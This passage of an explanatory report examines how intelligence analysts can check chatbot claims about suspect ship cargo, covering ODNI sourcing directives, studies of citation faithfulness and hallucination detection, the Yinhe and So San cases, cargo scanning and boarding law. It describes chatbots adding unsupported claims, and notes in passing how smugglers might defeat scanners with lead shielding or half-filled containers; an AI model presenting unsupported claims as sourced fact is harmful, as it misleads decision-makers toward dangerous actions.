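In the invented frequency converter example, the manifest line read "frequency converters, 40 units", and the chatbot rewrote it as "The vessel is carrying 40 controlled frequency converters for use in uranium enrichment." That sentence contains three claims: that 40 converters are aboard, that they are controlled models, and that they are for enrichment.

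The analyst then looks for a record to support each claim. The manifest line is the record for the first claim, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list is the obvious one for the second. The folder contains no record of what the converters are for, so the third claim rests only on the chatbot's earlier answer. This second step therefore stops the most harmful part of the error, but only if the analyst refuses to count anything the chatbot wrote as a record.

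The analyst corrects the other two claims by comparing their wording with the manifest. The analyst changes "is carrying" to "the manifest lists" and removes "controlled" because the manifest line gives no specifications to support it.

The later steps catch errors that would survive this comparison. Suppose the manifest had said "frequency converters for gas centrifuges" but belonged to a different ship also called the Golden Star. Every word of the claim would match its record, and only the fourth step would expose the mistake. If a commercial trade database lists the same converters, the fifth step should show that it copied the bill of lading. The sixth step would identify other uses for the converters, such as in waterworks and machine tools.

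For the eighth step, a supervisor could give a colleague the manifest line alone and ask what it shows about the cargo. Someone who has read the draft will probably read the line with centrifuges in mind. The colleague should also write down an answer before seeing the chatbot's, so that there is a record of it if the chatbot's answer changes their mind.

After these checks, the claim might read: "The ship's manifest, which repeats the shipper's description, lists 40 frequency converters. It does not give their specifications or name the end user. Many industries use such equipment, and some models can drive gas centrifuges. We have no information that these are for enrichment." A commander who reads this is much more likely to ask for a data sheet than to send a boarding team.

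### What Directives 203 and 206 require

American intelligence agencies already have rules that call for much of this, mainly Intelligence Community Directive 203, on analysis, and Directive 206, on sourcing. Both date from January 2015, and ODNI approved the analytic standards again in June 2023, according to its *IC Analytic Standards*.

Under ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the text of Directive 203, a report should separate the information in its sources from the analyst's assumptions and judgements. For example, "the manifest lists 40 frequency converters" is information, "these are controlled models" is an assumption, and "the ship is supplying an enrichment programme" is a judgement that depends on that assumption. The report should state such an assumption and explain what happens to the judgement if the assumption is wrong; in this case, the judgement would no longer hold.

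The directive also fixes the vocabulary for likelihood:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

The alarms in the earlier calculation on rare cargo each had a 0.9 per cent chance of being right, which is just below the bottom of this scale.

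The directive distinguishes confidence from likelihood. Confidence describes how good the basis for a judgement is, and an analyst must not state it in the same sentence as a likelihood. So the analyst might write, "The converters are likely to be for industrial use. Our confidence in this judgement is low because we have not seen their specifications."

Reports should also assess plausible alternative explanations. ODNI calls this particularly important when an unlikely event could have a large impact, and a suspected shipment of nuclear parts fits that description.

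ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (Directive 206) requires a numbered endnote wherever a judgement depends on a source. The endnote should cite the "most original source" that presents the information in a usable form, and identify it precisely enough for a reader to retrieve it. Reports must also describe anything that affects a source's quality, such as its age, possible bias or the chance of deception. ODNI strongly encourages a summary of which sources matter most and which meaningfully support or contradict each other.

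An analyst who tried to write an endnote for the phrase "for use in uranium enrichment" would find no source to cite. But a careless analyst could hide this gap by citing the manifest in a single endnote at the end of the sentence.

The sourcing directive also requires agencies to keep a record of sources that might disappear, in most cases for at least a year. One of its examples is "a chat session transcript". In 2015 that presumably meant a chat between people, but the requirement would also suit an analyst's conversation with a chatbot.

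The directive covers only the types of report that agencies have designated, and it isn't known whether the report on the Chinese ship was one of them. It also makes an exception for urgent cases, including "time-sensitive or unit-level military operations". The agency can send out such a report without full sourcing, as long as it reissues the report with the sourcing as soon as feasible and within 30 days. Forces could therefore board a ship because of a report weeks before the agency adds its endnotes.

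In December 2024 ODNI updated a supplementary standard, ICS 206-01, to cover AI tools. Pangea Research, which explains these rules for open-source investigators, says the standard requires analysts to cite an AI tool as a source, in enough detail for readers to judge what it contributed. The prompt, model version and settings all matter because changing any of them can change the answer. When a data provider isn't the original source, the citation should also say where the data came from, which would help a reader notice that a trade database had copied a bill of lading.

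The standard covers public and commercial information, but the chatbot in the Chinese ship case also drew on secret intercepts. Bob Wilkinson, a retired Army intelligence officer who trains open-source analysts, told Federal News Network that the standard applies to "all source analysis", which combines both kinds. A citation to the tool is useful only in addition to a citation to the original source, because "Chatbot, version 4, 12 April" records how the analyst got the claim about centrifuges but isn't evidence that the claim is true.

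### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Listing innocent explanations is easy to do half-heartedly. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, developed a more systematic method called analysis of competing hypotheses, which he described in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). The analyst lists every reasonable explanation and the evidence, then marks whether each piece of evidence fits or conflicts with each explanation. The analyst then tries to reject explanations, and prefers the one with the least evidence against it over the one with the most evidence for it.

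Here is the method applied to the converters, with some invented evidence added:

| Evidence | For centrifuges | For water pumps | For high-speed machine tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifest lists 40 frequency converters | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Ship called at an Iranian port in March | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Data sheet gives a maximum of 60 hertz | Conflicts | Fits | Conflicts |
| Company register lists the consignee as a pump supplier | Conflicts | Fits | Conflicts |

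The first two rows fit all three explanations, so they give an analyst little help in choosing among them, though someone who considered only the centrifuge column might see them as a growing case for centrifuges. The data sheet matters far more. The company register is weaker evidence than it appears in the table, since a procurement network could use a pump supplier as a front.

Heuer also recommended asking how the conclusion would change if a crucial piece of evidence were wrong, and writing down what future evidence would overturn the conclusion. In this case, the analyst should check that the data sheet belongs to the model on the ship.

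Tests of the method have been disappointing. Lehner and colleagues tried it on 24 people in 2008 and found that it reduced confirmation bias only among those with no professional experience of analysis. In 2018, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami gave intelligence analysts a probability task with known correct answers, comparing those who had just learned the method with others from the same cohort who had not. The trained group was better at judging which information was useful, but its final probabilities were slightly less accurate. Dhami, Belton and Mandel reported in a companion paper (2019) that the trained analysts skipped some of the steps.

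Accuracy may be lower partly because the labels "fits" and "conflicts" don't distinguish a data sheet that almost rules out centrifuges from a company record that makes them a little less likely. The table also has no place for the base rate, even though ordinary industrial buyers vastly outnumber enrichment programmes.

The researchers in the 2018 study got much better results from a simpler method, which was to adjust each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 per cent and then average them across analysts. Together, the two steps cut the average error by 61 per cent. A team assessing a suspicious cargo could do much the same by having several people write down their estimates separately.

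These studies were small and used artificial tasks, so they don't show that the method is useless. A reviewer can inspect a table like this, and making one may stop an analyst from forgetting the waterworks. ODNI's Directive 203 requires analysts to consider alternatives but doesn't prescribe this method.

### Citations that don't support the sentence

Many chatbots cite sources, which makes the original record much quicker to find, but these citations are less reliable than they look. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models research 130 questions on the web and write reports with links. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94 per cent of the links worked and at least 80 per cent led to a page on the right topic. But the page supported the facts in the sentence that cited it only 39 to 77 per cent of the time, depending on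 the model.

When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of citations that supported the claims they were attached to fell from 79 to 17 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The links stayed sound. The researchers think the models mix up facts when they have too many passages to combine. If so, analysts have another reason to give a chatbot only the relevant papers.

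The real failure rate may be lower than these figures suggest. A language model judged the claims and marked uncertain cases as unsupported. The software also assumed that a link at the end of a passage applied to all the uncited sentences before it, so it may have counted some links as failures for claims they were never meant to support. These reports covered the open web, so the percentages don't apply directly to a folder of shipping papers.

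A source can support the sentence that cites it and still not apply to the case. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a test of AI-written reports on Chinese law, separately checks whether a cited authority exists, whether the report describes it faithfully, and whether it applies to the case. Cargo reports need the same separate checks. For example, an analyst can quote the control list's entry on frequency changers perfectly in a report on a 60-hertz drive, but the entry doesn't apply to that drive.

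Software can also check a report claim by claim. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), one language model extracts the claims from a report, a program fetches the pages cited for each, and another model labels the claim "supported", "contradicted" or "insufficient". The system then calculates citation faithfulness, the share of *cited* claims that the sources support, and groundedness, the share of *all* claims that they support. If a report makes ten claims and cites sources for four, all correctly, it scores 100 per cent for faithfulness and 40 per cent for groundedness, because uncited claims don't affect faithfulness, however risky they are.

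To save money, the researchers had a small model summarise each page and gave the judging model only the summary. A summary of a bill of lading could easily drop "said to contain", and the judging model would then approve a claim that the original doesn't support.

Judging whether a source supports a claim is also difficult. Onweller and colleagues cite a 2024 benchmark for this task, on which a specially trained version of GPT-3.5 scored only 80 per cent on a measure that combines precision and recall. Newer models may do better, but even a model that made no errors would label a claim "supported" if it matched the manifest of the wrong ship, unless the software also checked the ship's identity.

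### Asking the same question many times

Some errors come from guessing, and guesses tend to vary. If an analyst asks a chatbot ten times for the converters' top frequency and gets several different figures, the chatbot is probably guessing.

Simply comparing the answers' wording would raise too many alarms, because "1,000 hertz" and "The maximum is 1 kHz" look different but mean the same. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solved this by grouping answers by meaning. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other, which a language model decides. The spread across the groups is the semantic entropy:

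entropy = −Σ *p* × ln *p*

Here *p* is the share of answers in each group, and the sum covers all the groups. This is the simpler of two versions; the other also uses the probabilities that the model assigns to its words. A high entropy suggests that the model is guessing. If five of the ten answers give 1,000 hertz, three give 600 and two give 400, the entropy is 1.03. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if they all differed.

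Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on trivia, science and maths questions with models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families. They measured its performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector would score 1. Semantic entropy scored 0.79 on average, compared with about 0.69 or 0.70 for the three rival methods, but it still ranked about one pair in five the wrong way round.

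The method can also work on longer text. The researchers' software broke biographies written by GPT-4 into single claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and had the model answer each question three more times. An analyst could check a draft report the same way.

The software also raises false alarms. For one trivia question, some answers gave a full date and others only the year. The software put them in different groups and wrongly treated the model as uncertain.

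These tests don't closely resemble reading a manifest, because the researchers withheld the passages that contained the answers. When the models had those passages, they made too few mistakes to study. The method should work for questions about a figure missing from the manifest, but it can't detect a misreading that the model repeats every time. If poor scanning has turned "60.0" into "600" on the data sheet, all ten answers will probably be 600.

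### Errors that a model repeats

Farquhar and colleagues say that semantic entropy doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how badly detection methods do in such cases. They took questions a model had answered wrongly and asked each one 15 more times. They classed an error as consistent if every new answer meant the same as the first.

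They then tested several methods on four models, using science and trivia questions. One simply asks the model whether its answer is true. Another, a probe, is a small network that looks for signs of error in the model's internal numbers. The probe results here are for topics it hadn't trained on. The AUROC ranges were:

| Method | Errors that vary | Errors the model repeats every time |
|---|---|---|
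| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe of the model's internal numbers | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| The same, plus a probe of a second model | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

Semantic entropy was no better than chance at detecting repeated errors, and often worse. This nearly follows from the definition, because a repeated error has an entropy of about zero, the same as the most consistent correct answers. Other correct answers vary slightly, so they look more suspicious than the error.

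Bigger models may not fix this. Tan and colleagues found that larger models in the Qwen and Llama families made far fewer errors that changed when the question was asked again, but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more. So as a model improves, asking again reveals a smaller share of its remaining mistakes. These were open models from around 2024, answering quiz questions from memory, and nobody seems to have published the same test on current chatbots with supplied documents.

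If an analyst asked a chatbot "Could this be for a nuclear programme?" ten times, it would probably answer "yes" every time. An analyst who took that agreement as confirmation would be more confident than one who had asked once, but would have no more evidence.

### A second model as checker

Using a different model, the last row of the table, can help because two models that learned from different text often have different misconceptions. Of the questions on which a Qwen model consistently gave the same wrong answer, a larger Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6 per cent.

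The overlap in the models' errors is probably larger when both read the same ambiguous document. In February 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact began routinely asking leading chatbots about claims it was checking, and it found 39 major errors in five months. Most of the models it asked said that an AI-generated picture of a broken aircraft window was real. In NewsGuard (2025), an audit of 11 chatbots, 94 of 330 answers to questions about false news stories contained false information. The most widely repeated story was about a Chinese military cargo plane flying to Iran. An analyst who asked several chatbots about that flight could have received the same false answer from more than one.

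The three intelligence veterans writing in The Cipher Brief cite research from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford on an "artificial hivemind", in which different models produce similar output. If two models learned from the same articles linking frequency converters with centrifuges, the second is a poor check on the first.

A second model can also be bad at checking references. *GhostCite* (2026) gave 13 models a list of 100 academic references, half of them invalid, and asked which were valid. Even with web search, the models averaged 38 per cent accuracy, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The best, ERNIE, got 56 per cent. It flagged all 50 invalid references but also 44 of the 50 valid ones, so its warnings were little help in telling them apart.

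Looking up a reference, bill of lading number or IMO number is a better way to check that it exists than asking a second model. A second model is more useful for a narrow question about a particular record, such as "Does this line state an end-user?" The analyst can check its answer by reading the line, which takes seconds.

### Checking within the time available

One objection to these checks is that they take away the speed that AI was supposed to bring. If a chatbot summarises a folder in ten seconds and an analyst then spends an hour confirming the summary, the analyst might as well have read the folder. ODNI's Directive 203 requires analysis to arrive early enough for someone to act on it.

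The objection is strongest if every output needs a full check. Suppose a team gets 300 summaries a day and a full check takes 40 minutes. Checking them all would take 200 hours. But if only six contain a claim that could lead to a report or an operation, checking those six takes four hours. The other summaries may only help an analyst decide what to read next, and the analyst will soon find any mistake when reading the document.

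The directive allows this by having agencies apply its standards in a way that suits a report's purpose and timeline. A sensible scale might require the first three steps for anything an analyst shares, the first seven for a circulated report, and all eight, plus a specialist, for a claim that could lead to armed people boarding a ship.

Analysts who check an AI tool's claims against the sources still keep much of the time the tool saves, since finding a record often takes longer than reading it. A chatbot that finds one line about frequency converters in 5,000 pages has saved days of work, and an analyst can check that line in a minute. Unsupported conclusions take longer to check because they need a specialist. The Cipher Brief has argued that the standards for sourcing and confidence should be kept but redesigned for machine-assisted work.

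It is hard to match the effort spent checking a claim to the stakes, because the writer often doesn't know them. An analyst may write a routine note about a manifest, and a week later somebody planning a boarding may find it in a database. Anyone acting on a claim therefore needs to know how far it has been checked. A line such as "Nobody has compared this with the manifest" would be enough, if it stayed attached to the claim.

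Directive 206's exception for urgent cases also works against this principle, because it relaxes the sourcing rules for some of the operations where a mistake would do the most harm. Analysts can reasonably leave the endnotes until after an emergency, but they still need to open the manifest during it.

The veterans in The Cipher Brief suggest a routine that adds little work: save the question and the answer, note which parts have support, write down what the analyst believes independently of the AI, and later check whether the answer was right. They also suggest asking "what would disconfirm it?" before accepting an answer. They claim that asking this catches more errors than any AI policy, but offer no data. They say organisations skip the later check most often, and without it nobody learns how often the tool is wrong about cargo.

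Checking only the alarming claims also misses weapons-related cargo that the tool reports as harmless. If a chatbot reports "ordinary industrial goods" for a shipment that contains centrifuge parts, nobody has a reason to look again. A team could find some of these mistakes by fully checking a small random sample of the reassuring answers, but because such cargo is rare, it would mostly learn how often the tool misreads ordinary goods.

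## How the cargo itself is checked

An analyst can trace every claim in a report to its source and still be wrong about the cargo, because the shipper may have lied in the original shipping document. Checking the cargo therefore requires evidence that doesn't come from the shipper. Ways of getting it range from emailing a manufacturer to sending an armed team to board the ship.

### From port records to a boarding at sea

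Governments have six main ways to check cargo, listed here from least to most intrusive. The times are rough estimates because they depend on who cooperates.

| Check | What it can settle | Time | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loading and port records | Whether a particular container went aboard, and where it came off | Hours to days | The description of the goods is still the shipper's |
| Shipper, manufacturer and buyer | Which model it is, and whether it suits the buyer's business | Hours to weeks | A front company lies or warns the smugglers |
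| Fresh satellite or aerial images | Where the ship stopped, and whether deck cargo is still there | Hours to days | Analysts read too much into the outside of a box |
| Question to the flag state | Whether its government knows about the cargo or will allow a search | A day to weeks | The question reveals the suspicion, and someone moves the cargo |
| Inspection at the next port | What is in the containers | Days to weeks | Delay, claims for compensation and embarrassment |
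| Boarding at sea | The ship's identity, its papers and any cargo within reach | Hours | Deaths, or a crisis with the flag state |

In the invented case of the forty frequency converters, a manufacturer's data sheet could settle whether they are controlled models without anyone going near the ship.

Boarding at sea is the most dangerous way to check cargo, and on a container ship it can reveal less than a port inspection. Containers stand so close together that a boarding team can't open many of the doors, and moving the containers takes a crane. The team can read the papers, question the crew and find a container by its number, but it may have to send the ship to a port to see inside the container.

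### The Yinhe in 1993

In 1993, decades before chatbots, the United States made a false claim about weapons-related cargo on another Chinese ship. Early that summer, American intelligence learned that Iran had placed a large order with China for chemicals that could be used in weapons. The Americans tracked and photographed the container ship Yinhe after it left the Chinese port of Dalian on 15 July, according to the Los Angeles Times (1993). They believed it was carrying thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas, and thionyl chloride, an ingredient of nerve gas. The alleged shipment filled at least 24 containers, according to *China Rebukes U.S. Error*, an Associated Press report in the Roanoke Times (1993).

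Van Heijst's *Spy vs Spy* (2018) includes excerpts from a 2001 interview with John Tkacik, who was the State Department's chief intelligence analyst for China. He was speaking from memory, and some of his dates can't be right. He recalled that officials considered the intelligence "solid gold" and put it in the President's daily briefing. Tony Lake, the national security adviser, was determined to stop the ship.

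Some officials wondered whether China was setting them up. The CIA also worried that China would get rid of the evidence if it learned of the suspicion. So diplomats first asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry, in general terms, whether Chinese law banned the sale of such a chemical, and the ministry said the next day that it did. They didn't mention the Yinhe until it had left Chinese ports.

Meanwhile, the Americans tried the less intrusive checks. At their request, customs officers in Singapore boarded the ship and asked for the manifest, which confirmed that the suspect container was aboard and listed it as bound for Iran. The officers wanted to look inside, but the containers were packed too tightly to open the doors. In Jakarta, American military attachés watched the ship throughout its 12 hours in port, but nobody had yet seen what was in the container.

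The Yinhe reached the Gulf on 3 August with US warships following it. China then made the dispute public, accusing the United States of bullying and saying the ship was carrying stationery, metals and machine parts. American officials also became more definite. The Independent's *US cargo threat* quotes Secretary of State Warren Christopher as saying, "We have reliable information that there are chemical weapons on board that ship." The intelligence was about ingredients for such weapons, so his statement went beyond the intelligence even if the intelligence was correct.

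*US thwarts 'suspicious' cargo ship* (Richards, 1993) reported that the US Navy kept the ship from passing the Strait of Hormuz and that the United Arab Emirates, under American pressure, refused to let it dock at Dubai. American officials accepted that they had no legal authority to board it on the high seas, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Saudis May Inspect Chinese Cargo Due in Iran* (1993). Washington first wanted its own warships to search it, but China refused. The Independent reported that China offered to have the cargo checked at Dubai. The two governments eventually settled on the Saudi port of Dammam, with Saudi officials in charge and American experts advising them.

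The search began on 28 August. According to Tkacik, the inspectors went straight to the suspect container and found "toys, ballpoint pens, and a lot of anodyne stuff". They then searched the rest of the ship's 628 containers. Sources in Saudi Arabia told the Associated Press that some chemicals were aboard, but apparently not the suspected consignment. On 4 September, the State Department admitted that the search had "revealed no evidence of these chemicals", according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says*.

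The inspection took about a week, but the ship had already waited more than three weeks while the parties argued over who should do it. If they had agreed on a neutral port earlier, they would have had the same answer much sooner.

### What the false claim cost

The ship's owner, COSCO, demanded $12.93 million for lost revenue and damage to its reputation. The State Department refused to pay and said it had told China before the search that it would accept no financial liability, according to a chronology by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (2011). The department called the episode "unfortunate" but did not apologise.

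The loss of credibility probably mattered more than the money. The United States had just imposed sanctions on China over alleged sales of missile parts to Pakistan. The Los Angeles Times' *China Asks U.S. Apology, Damages for Search of Ship* reported that Chinese officials argued that if American intelligence was wrong about the Yinhe, it could be wrong about the missiles too. Tkacik says China kept citing the case to dismiss other American claims. Former CIA director Robert Gates worried that the case would make officials too cautious about acting on good intelligence.

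China continued to cooperate, though. In January 1994, searchers found banned chemicals from China on another, non-Chinese ship. A State Department official said the Chinese had "cooperated fully", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Banned Chemicals Found on Ship With Cargo From China*.

Nobody has publicly established how the Americans came to be wrong about the Yinhe. Some officials insisted that the chemicals had been aboard at the start and that the crew had unloaded or dumped them. One admitted that "you can't track a ship minute by minute", but the ship had been under surveillance since Dalian, so a secret transfer of 24 containers is hard to believe.

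Stanford University News Service's *U.S. caught in its own game playing on arms control, scholar says* gives another explanation. Di Hua, a Stanford researcher and former senior engineer in China's missile programme, said his sources in China told him that the chemicals were on the ship's original loading list but that Chinese customs had stopped the export. If so, the American agent's report was accurate when he wrote it but out of date by the time the ship sailed.

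That would explain both the confident intelligence and the failed search, but it is second-hand and comes from unnamed sources. It also doesn't explain why the container the Americans had singled out was still aboard, full of toys. Tkacik couldn't tell whether China had planted the story or the intelligence was wrong. Hua said it wasn't a planned sting.

The inspection established what was on the ship when it reached Dammam, which was what mattered for Iran, but not what someone had planned to load in Dalian. Officials who trusted the original intelligence could therefore still believe it.

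### X-ray scans of containers

Inspectors can check many containers without unpacking them. A cargo scanner sends high-energy X-rays through the container, usually in about a minute, and detectors on the other side measure how much gets through. Thick or dense goods block more of the X-rays and look darker in the image.

A scan of a cargo container is harder to read than an airport scan of a suitcase. According to *Automated detection of smuggled high-risk security threats using Deep Learning* (2016), objects at different depths overlap in the image, and a container can hold any object that fits in it.

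Many scanners use two beam energies to estimate what the goods are made of. Suppose a block lets through 20 per cent of the beam at one energy and 30 per cent at the other. The ratio of the logarithms, ln 0.2 ÷ ln 0.3, is 1.34. A block twice as thick lets through 4 per cent and 9 per cent, and the ratio is still 1.34. So in principle, the ratio depends only on the material. But a real beam contains a range of energies, so the ratio also varies with thickness, and engineers have to correct for this with measurements of known materials.

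The 2016 review *Automated X-ray Image Analysis for Cargo Security* describes a system that classified each point in an image as organic material, light metal, iron or heavy metal. It confused water with aluminium up to 40 per cent of the time, even at the thickness where it worked best. Combining neighbouring points improved the results, but the system's developers later wrote that their method was unstable in practice.

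A scan is therefore better at showing shapes than at identifying materials. It could have distinguished the Yinhe's toys from drums of liquid within minutes, but it couldn't have shown whether the drums held thionyl chloride or a harmless liquid. A frequency converter would look like a metal cabinet full of electronics whether it ran at 60 hertz or 1,000.

### Software that compares the scan with the declaration

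Software can help officers by checking whether a scan matches the customs code on the manifest. One early program recorded how bright and dark areas were typically distributed in images of goods under each code. It then measured how much a new image differed from the pattern for its declared code. The program was 48 per cent accurate, with a false alarm rate of 5 per cent. That is much better than chance, but far from proof that a shipper lied. A later program did slightly better, though its developers left out containers that were less than half full. According to the 2016 review, a smuggler could simply half fill a container.

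Software does much better when it looks for one kind of thing:

| What the software looked for | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Any load in a container declared empty | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| A small load comparable to 1.5 kg of cocaine | 90% | 0.17% |
| A car | 100% | 0.22% |
| Small metal objects, such as a drill | 90% | 0.8% |

At these rates, a search of the Yinhe's 628 containers for small metal objects would have raised about five false alarms even if the ship carried none. Officers could open five containers in a morning, so the software would still have been useful.

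In some of these tests, researchers digitally inserted the hidden object into real scans, which may make it easier to spot than one a smuggler has hidden carefully. Developers also tested each program on only one type of scanner. All the results are at least ten years old, and image recognition has improved a great deal since.

Customs services now use such software routinely. *Artificial intelligence-based X-ray image analytics solution* (Utpat, Dhamanikar and Vijayakumar, 2026) describes how Indian customs includes it in a wider system for assessing risk. According to *Automating image analysis*, in the World Customs Organization's magazine *WCO News*, China's customs service runs only the recognition programs that relate to the goods declared for each image. The service found that goods under a single customs code can look very different, and that running several programs on one image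 raised more false alarms. Choosing programs by declaration avoids some of those alarms, but it gives a dishonest shipper some influence over what the software looks for.

Even a perfect match between a scan and a customs code wouldn't show whether goods such as frequency converters are controlled, because the codes are too broad.

*Rapid muon tomography for border security* (2025) proposes scanning cargo with muons, particles that cosmic rays create in the atmosphere and that pass easily through steel. After 10–20 seconds, the system would check whether the cargo scatters and absorbs muons as expected for the goods on the customs declaration. If not, it would keep scanning to build a three-dimensional image. The proposal relies on computer simulations, so its error rates at a working port are unknown.

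### Identifying a radioactive material by hand

An officer can use a hand-held detector to find out why a container is radioactive. Each radioactive material emits gamma rays at characteristic energies, measured in kiloelectronvolts (keV). The potassium in fertiliser emits them at 1,461 keV, caesium-137 at 662 and uranium-235 at 186. The detector counts the rays that arrive at each energy, and its software compares the peaks with a library of known materials.

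Some of those peaks are very close together. Radium, which is naturally present in some minerals, also emits gamma rays at about 186 keV. A hand-held detector can't separate the two peaks, so its software has to look for other peaks that only radium and its decay products would cause. If the detector is too far away or the officer takes too short a reading, those other peaks may not show up. Specialists can often resolve a doubtful reading from the stored data.

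A smuggler can also hide uranium behind lead, because a centimetre of lead stops nearly all gamma rays at 186 keV. But a thick block of lead shows up clearly on an X-ray, so officers have good reason to use both radiation detectors and X-rays.

Radiation portal alarms nearly always have innocent causes. Neither portals nor hand-held detectors can find most of the equipment a nuclear programme buys, because it is not radioactive. New centrifuge rotors are made of strong aluminium alloy, special steel or carbon fibre, and frequency converters, vacuum pumps and valves contain ordinary metals and electronics. The uranium goes in only after the buyer has assembled the machine, so a detector cannot distinguish a crate going to an enrichment plant from one going to a waterworks.

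Someone usually has to open the crate to identify such equipment. A specialist can read the model number on the nameplate, look up the specification and check for any software that raises its performance. That may settle whether the item is controlled.

### The So San in 2002

American intelligence was right that the So San was carrying weapons, but they still reached the buyer. The United States had tracked the freighter from North Korea since mid-November 2002 and suspected that it was taking missiles to Iraq, according to the Los Angeles Times (2002). Kerr reports in *U.S. Stops Then Releases Shipment of N. Korean missiles* that two Spanish warships intercepted it in the Arabian Sea on 9 December at American request. The ship was flying no flag, and someone had painted over its name.

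The captain refused to stop. Spanish snipers shot away the mast cables so a helicopter could get close enough to lower marines onto the ship, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A new doctrine and a Scud bust*. Nobody died, but the boarding was risky.

The manifest listed 40,000 sacks of cement and apparently nothing else. Under the sacks, the marines found 15 Scud missiles. The ship also carried 15 warheads, 23 containers of nitric acid for the missiles' fuel system and 85 barrels of unidentified chemicals. A boarding party can move sacks in a hold, unlike a sealed container deep in a stack.

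Yemen then said it had bought the missiles for its own defence and protested to Washington. After phone calls between the two governments, the United States released the ship on 11 December, and the missiles reached Yemen three days later. White House spokesman Ari Fleischer said there was no clear authority to seize them. The intelligence was right about the missiles but apparently wrong about Iraq, and the destination greatly affected what the United States could do.

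Law was probably not the only reason for the release. Yemen was helping the United States against al-Qaeda, and Fleischer said it posed no threat. American officials also accepted Yemen's promise to buy no more missiles from North Korea, although it had made similar promises before.

### When a state may board a foreign ship

On the high seas, only the state whose flag a ship flies normally has authority over it, so foreign warships need that state's consent to board. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea allows exceptions if a warship has reasonable grounds to suspect piracy, slave trading, unauthorised broadcasting or a lack of nationality. The American Society of International Law's *Boarding of North Korean Vessel on the High Seas* explains that the So San qualified because it flew no flag and hid its identity. Suspected weapons cargo is not one of the exceptions, and nobody doubted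 the Yinhe's nationality, so the Americans could not use these exceptions to board it.

The right to board a ship does not by itself include the right to seize its cargo. ASIL notes that carrying weapons by sea is not in itself illegal under international law, unless it breaks a treaty obligation of the state transporting them. The boarding party on the So San could therefore be certain it was looking at Scuds and still have no legal grounds to take them. If a boarding under these exceptions proves unjustified, the convention requires compensation for the ship's losses, provided the ship did nothing to invite suspicion.

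After the So San, the United States promoted the Proliferation Security Initiative, a scheme for intercepting such shipments. Byers (2003), in *Policing the Seas and Skies*, warned that the initiative could increase international instability if it included a right of pre-emptive self-defence. In practice, the United States has relied heavily on consent, signing boarding agreements with about a dozen flag states, including Liberia and Panama. Some of these agreements let it board a ship if the flag state doesn't answer a request within a few hours. China has no such agreement with the United States.

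Navies have wider powers in wartime. A country at war may stop and search neutral merchant ships outside neutral waters if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that they are carrying contraband, meaning goods of military use bound for the enemy. This rule appears in the San Remo Manual (1994), which is an influential statement of the law of naval warfare but not a treaty. The missiles on the So San were not contraband under this rule because Yemen was not an enemy.

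The United States might have claimed this right for the halted boarding in spring 2026, since Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* places it during the war with Iran. But the published accounts mention neither the ship's destination nor a legal basis for the operation.

Under both the peacetime exceptions and the wartime right, "reasonable grounds" requires facts that would make a sensible officer suspicious, but neither sets a percentage. The standard is lower than proof because the purpose of a search is to find out whether the suspicion is right. A chatbot's statement that nobody has compared with the manifest is unlikely to meet that standard. Given the risks of boarding a Chinese ship, a commander may want much better evidence than the law requires.

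## The rules for AI-assisted intelligence and how far they are followed

The law of the sea limits what a commander can do about a suspicious ship. Other rules govern how American analysts may use AI to identify a ship as suspicious, and some are much more binding than others. One of the most relevant rules, on warning readers about AI-written analysis, apparently lapsed in June 2026. The false report on the Chinese ship circulated that spring.

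### Which rules are binding

The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 makes the Director of National Intelligence responsible for ensuring that finished intelligence is objective, draws on all available sources and meets professional standards. Directives 203 and 206, on analysis and sourcing, implement this requirement. They apply however an agency produces a report, so an unsourced statement about centrifuges breaches them whether a chatbot or a person wrote it.

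| Rule | What it asks for | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Reform Act (2004) | Objective analysis that draws on all sources | Law |
| Directives 203 and 206 (2015) | Sources, stated uncertainty and alternative explanations | Binding on intelligence agencies |
| Standard 206-01 (2024 update) | A citation for any AI tool used | Binding on intelligence agencies, at least for open-source material |
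| National-security AI framework (2024) | A warning if analysis is based solely on AI output | Apparently rescinded |
| Pentagon's Responsible AI tenets (2021) | Oversight, testing and monitoring of AI systems | A memo that the Pentagon expects its components to follow |

The directives apply to the 18 members of the intelligence community, and Special Operations Command Pacific isn't one of them. Military doctrine uses the same analytic standards, but the published accounts of the Chinese ship episode don't show which rules the analyst's office followed.

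The Pentagon's six tenets are weaker. Alissa Czyz directed a review of them for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional watchdog. She said they are set out in a memo, "not a department instruction", according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, which carried NPR's reporting. She said people who build AI tools at the Pentagon understand that the tenets matter, but that they aren't rules.

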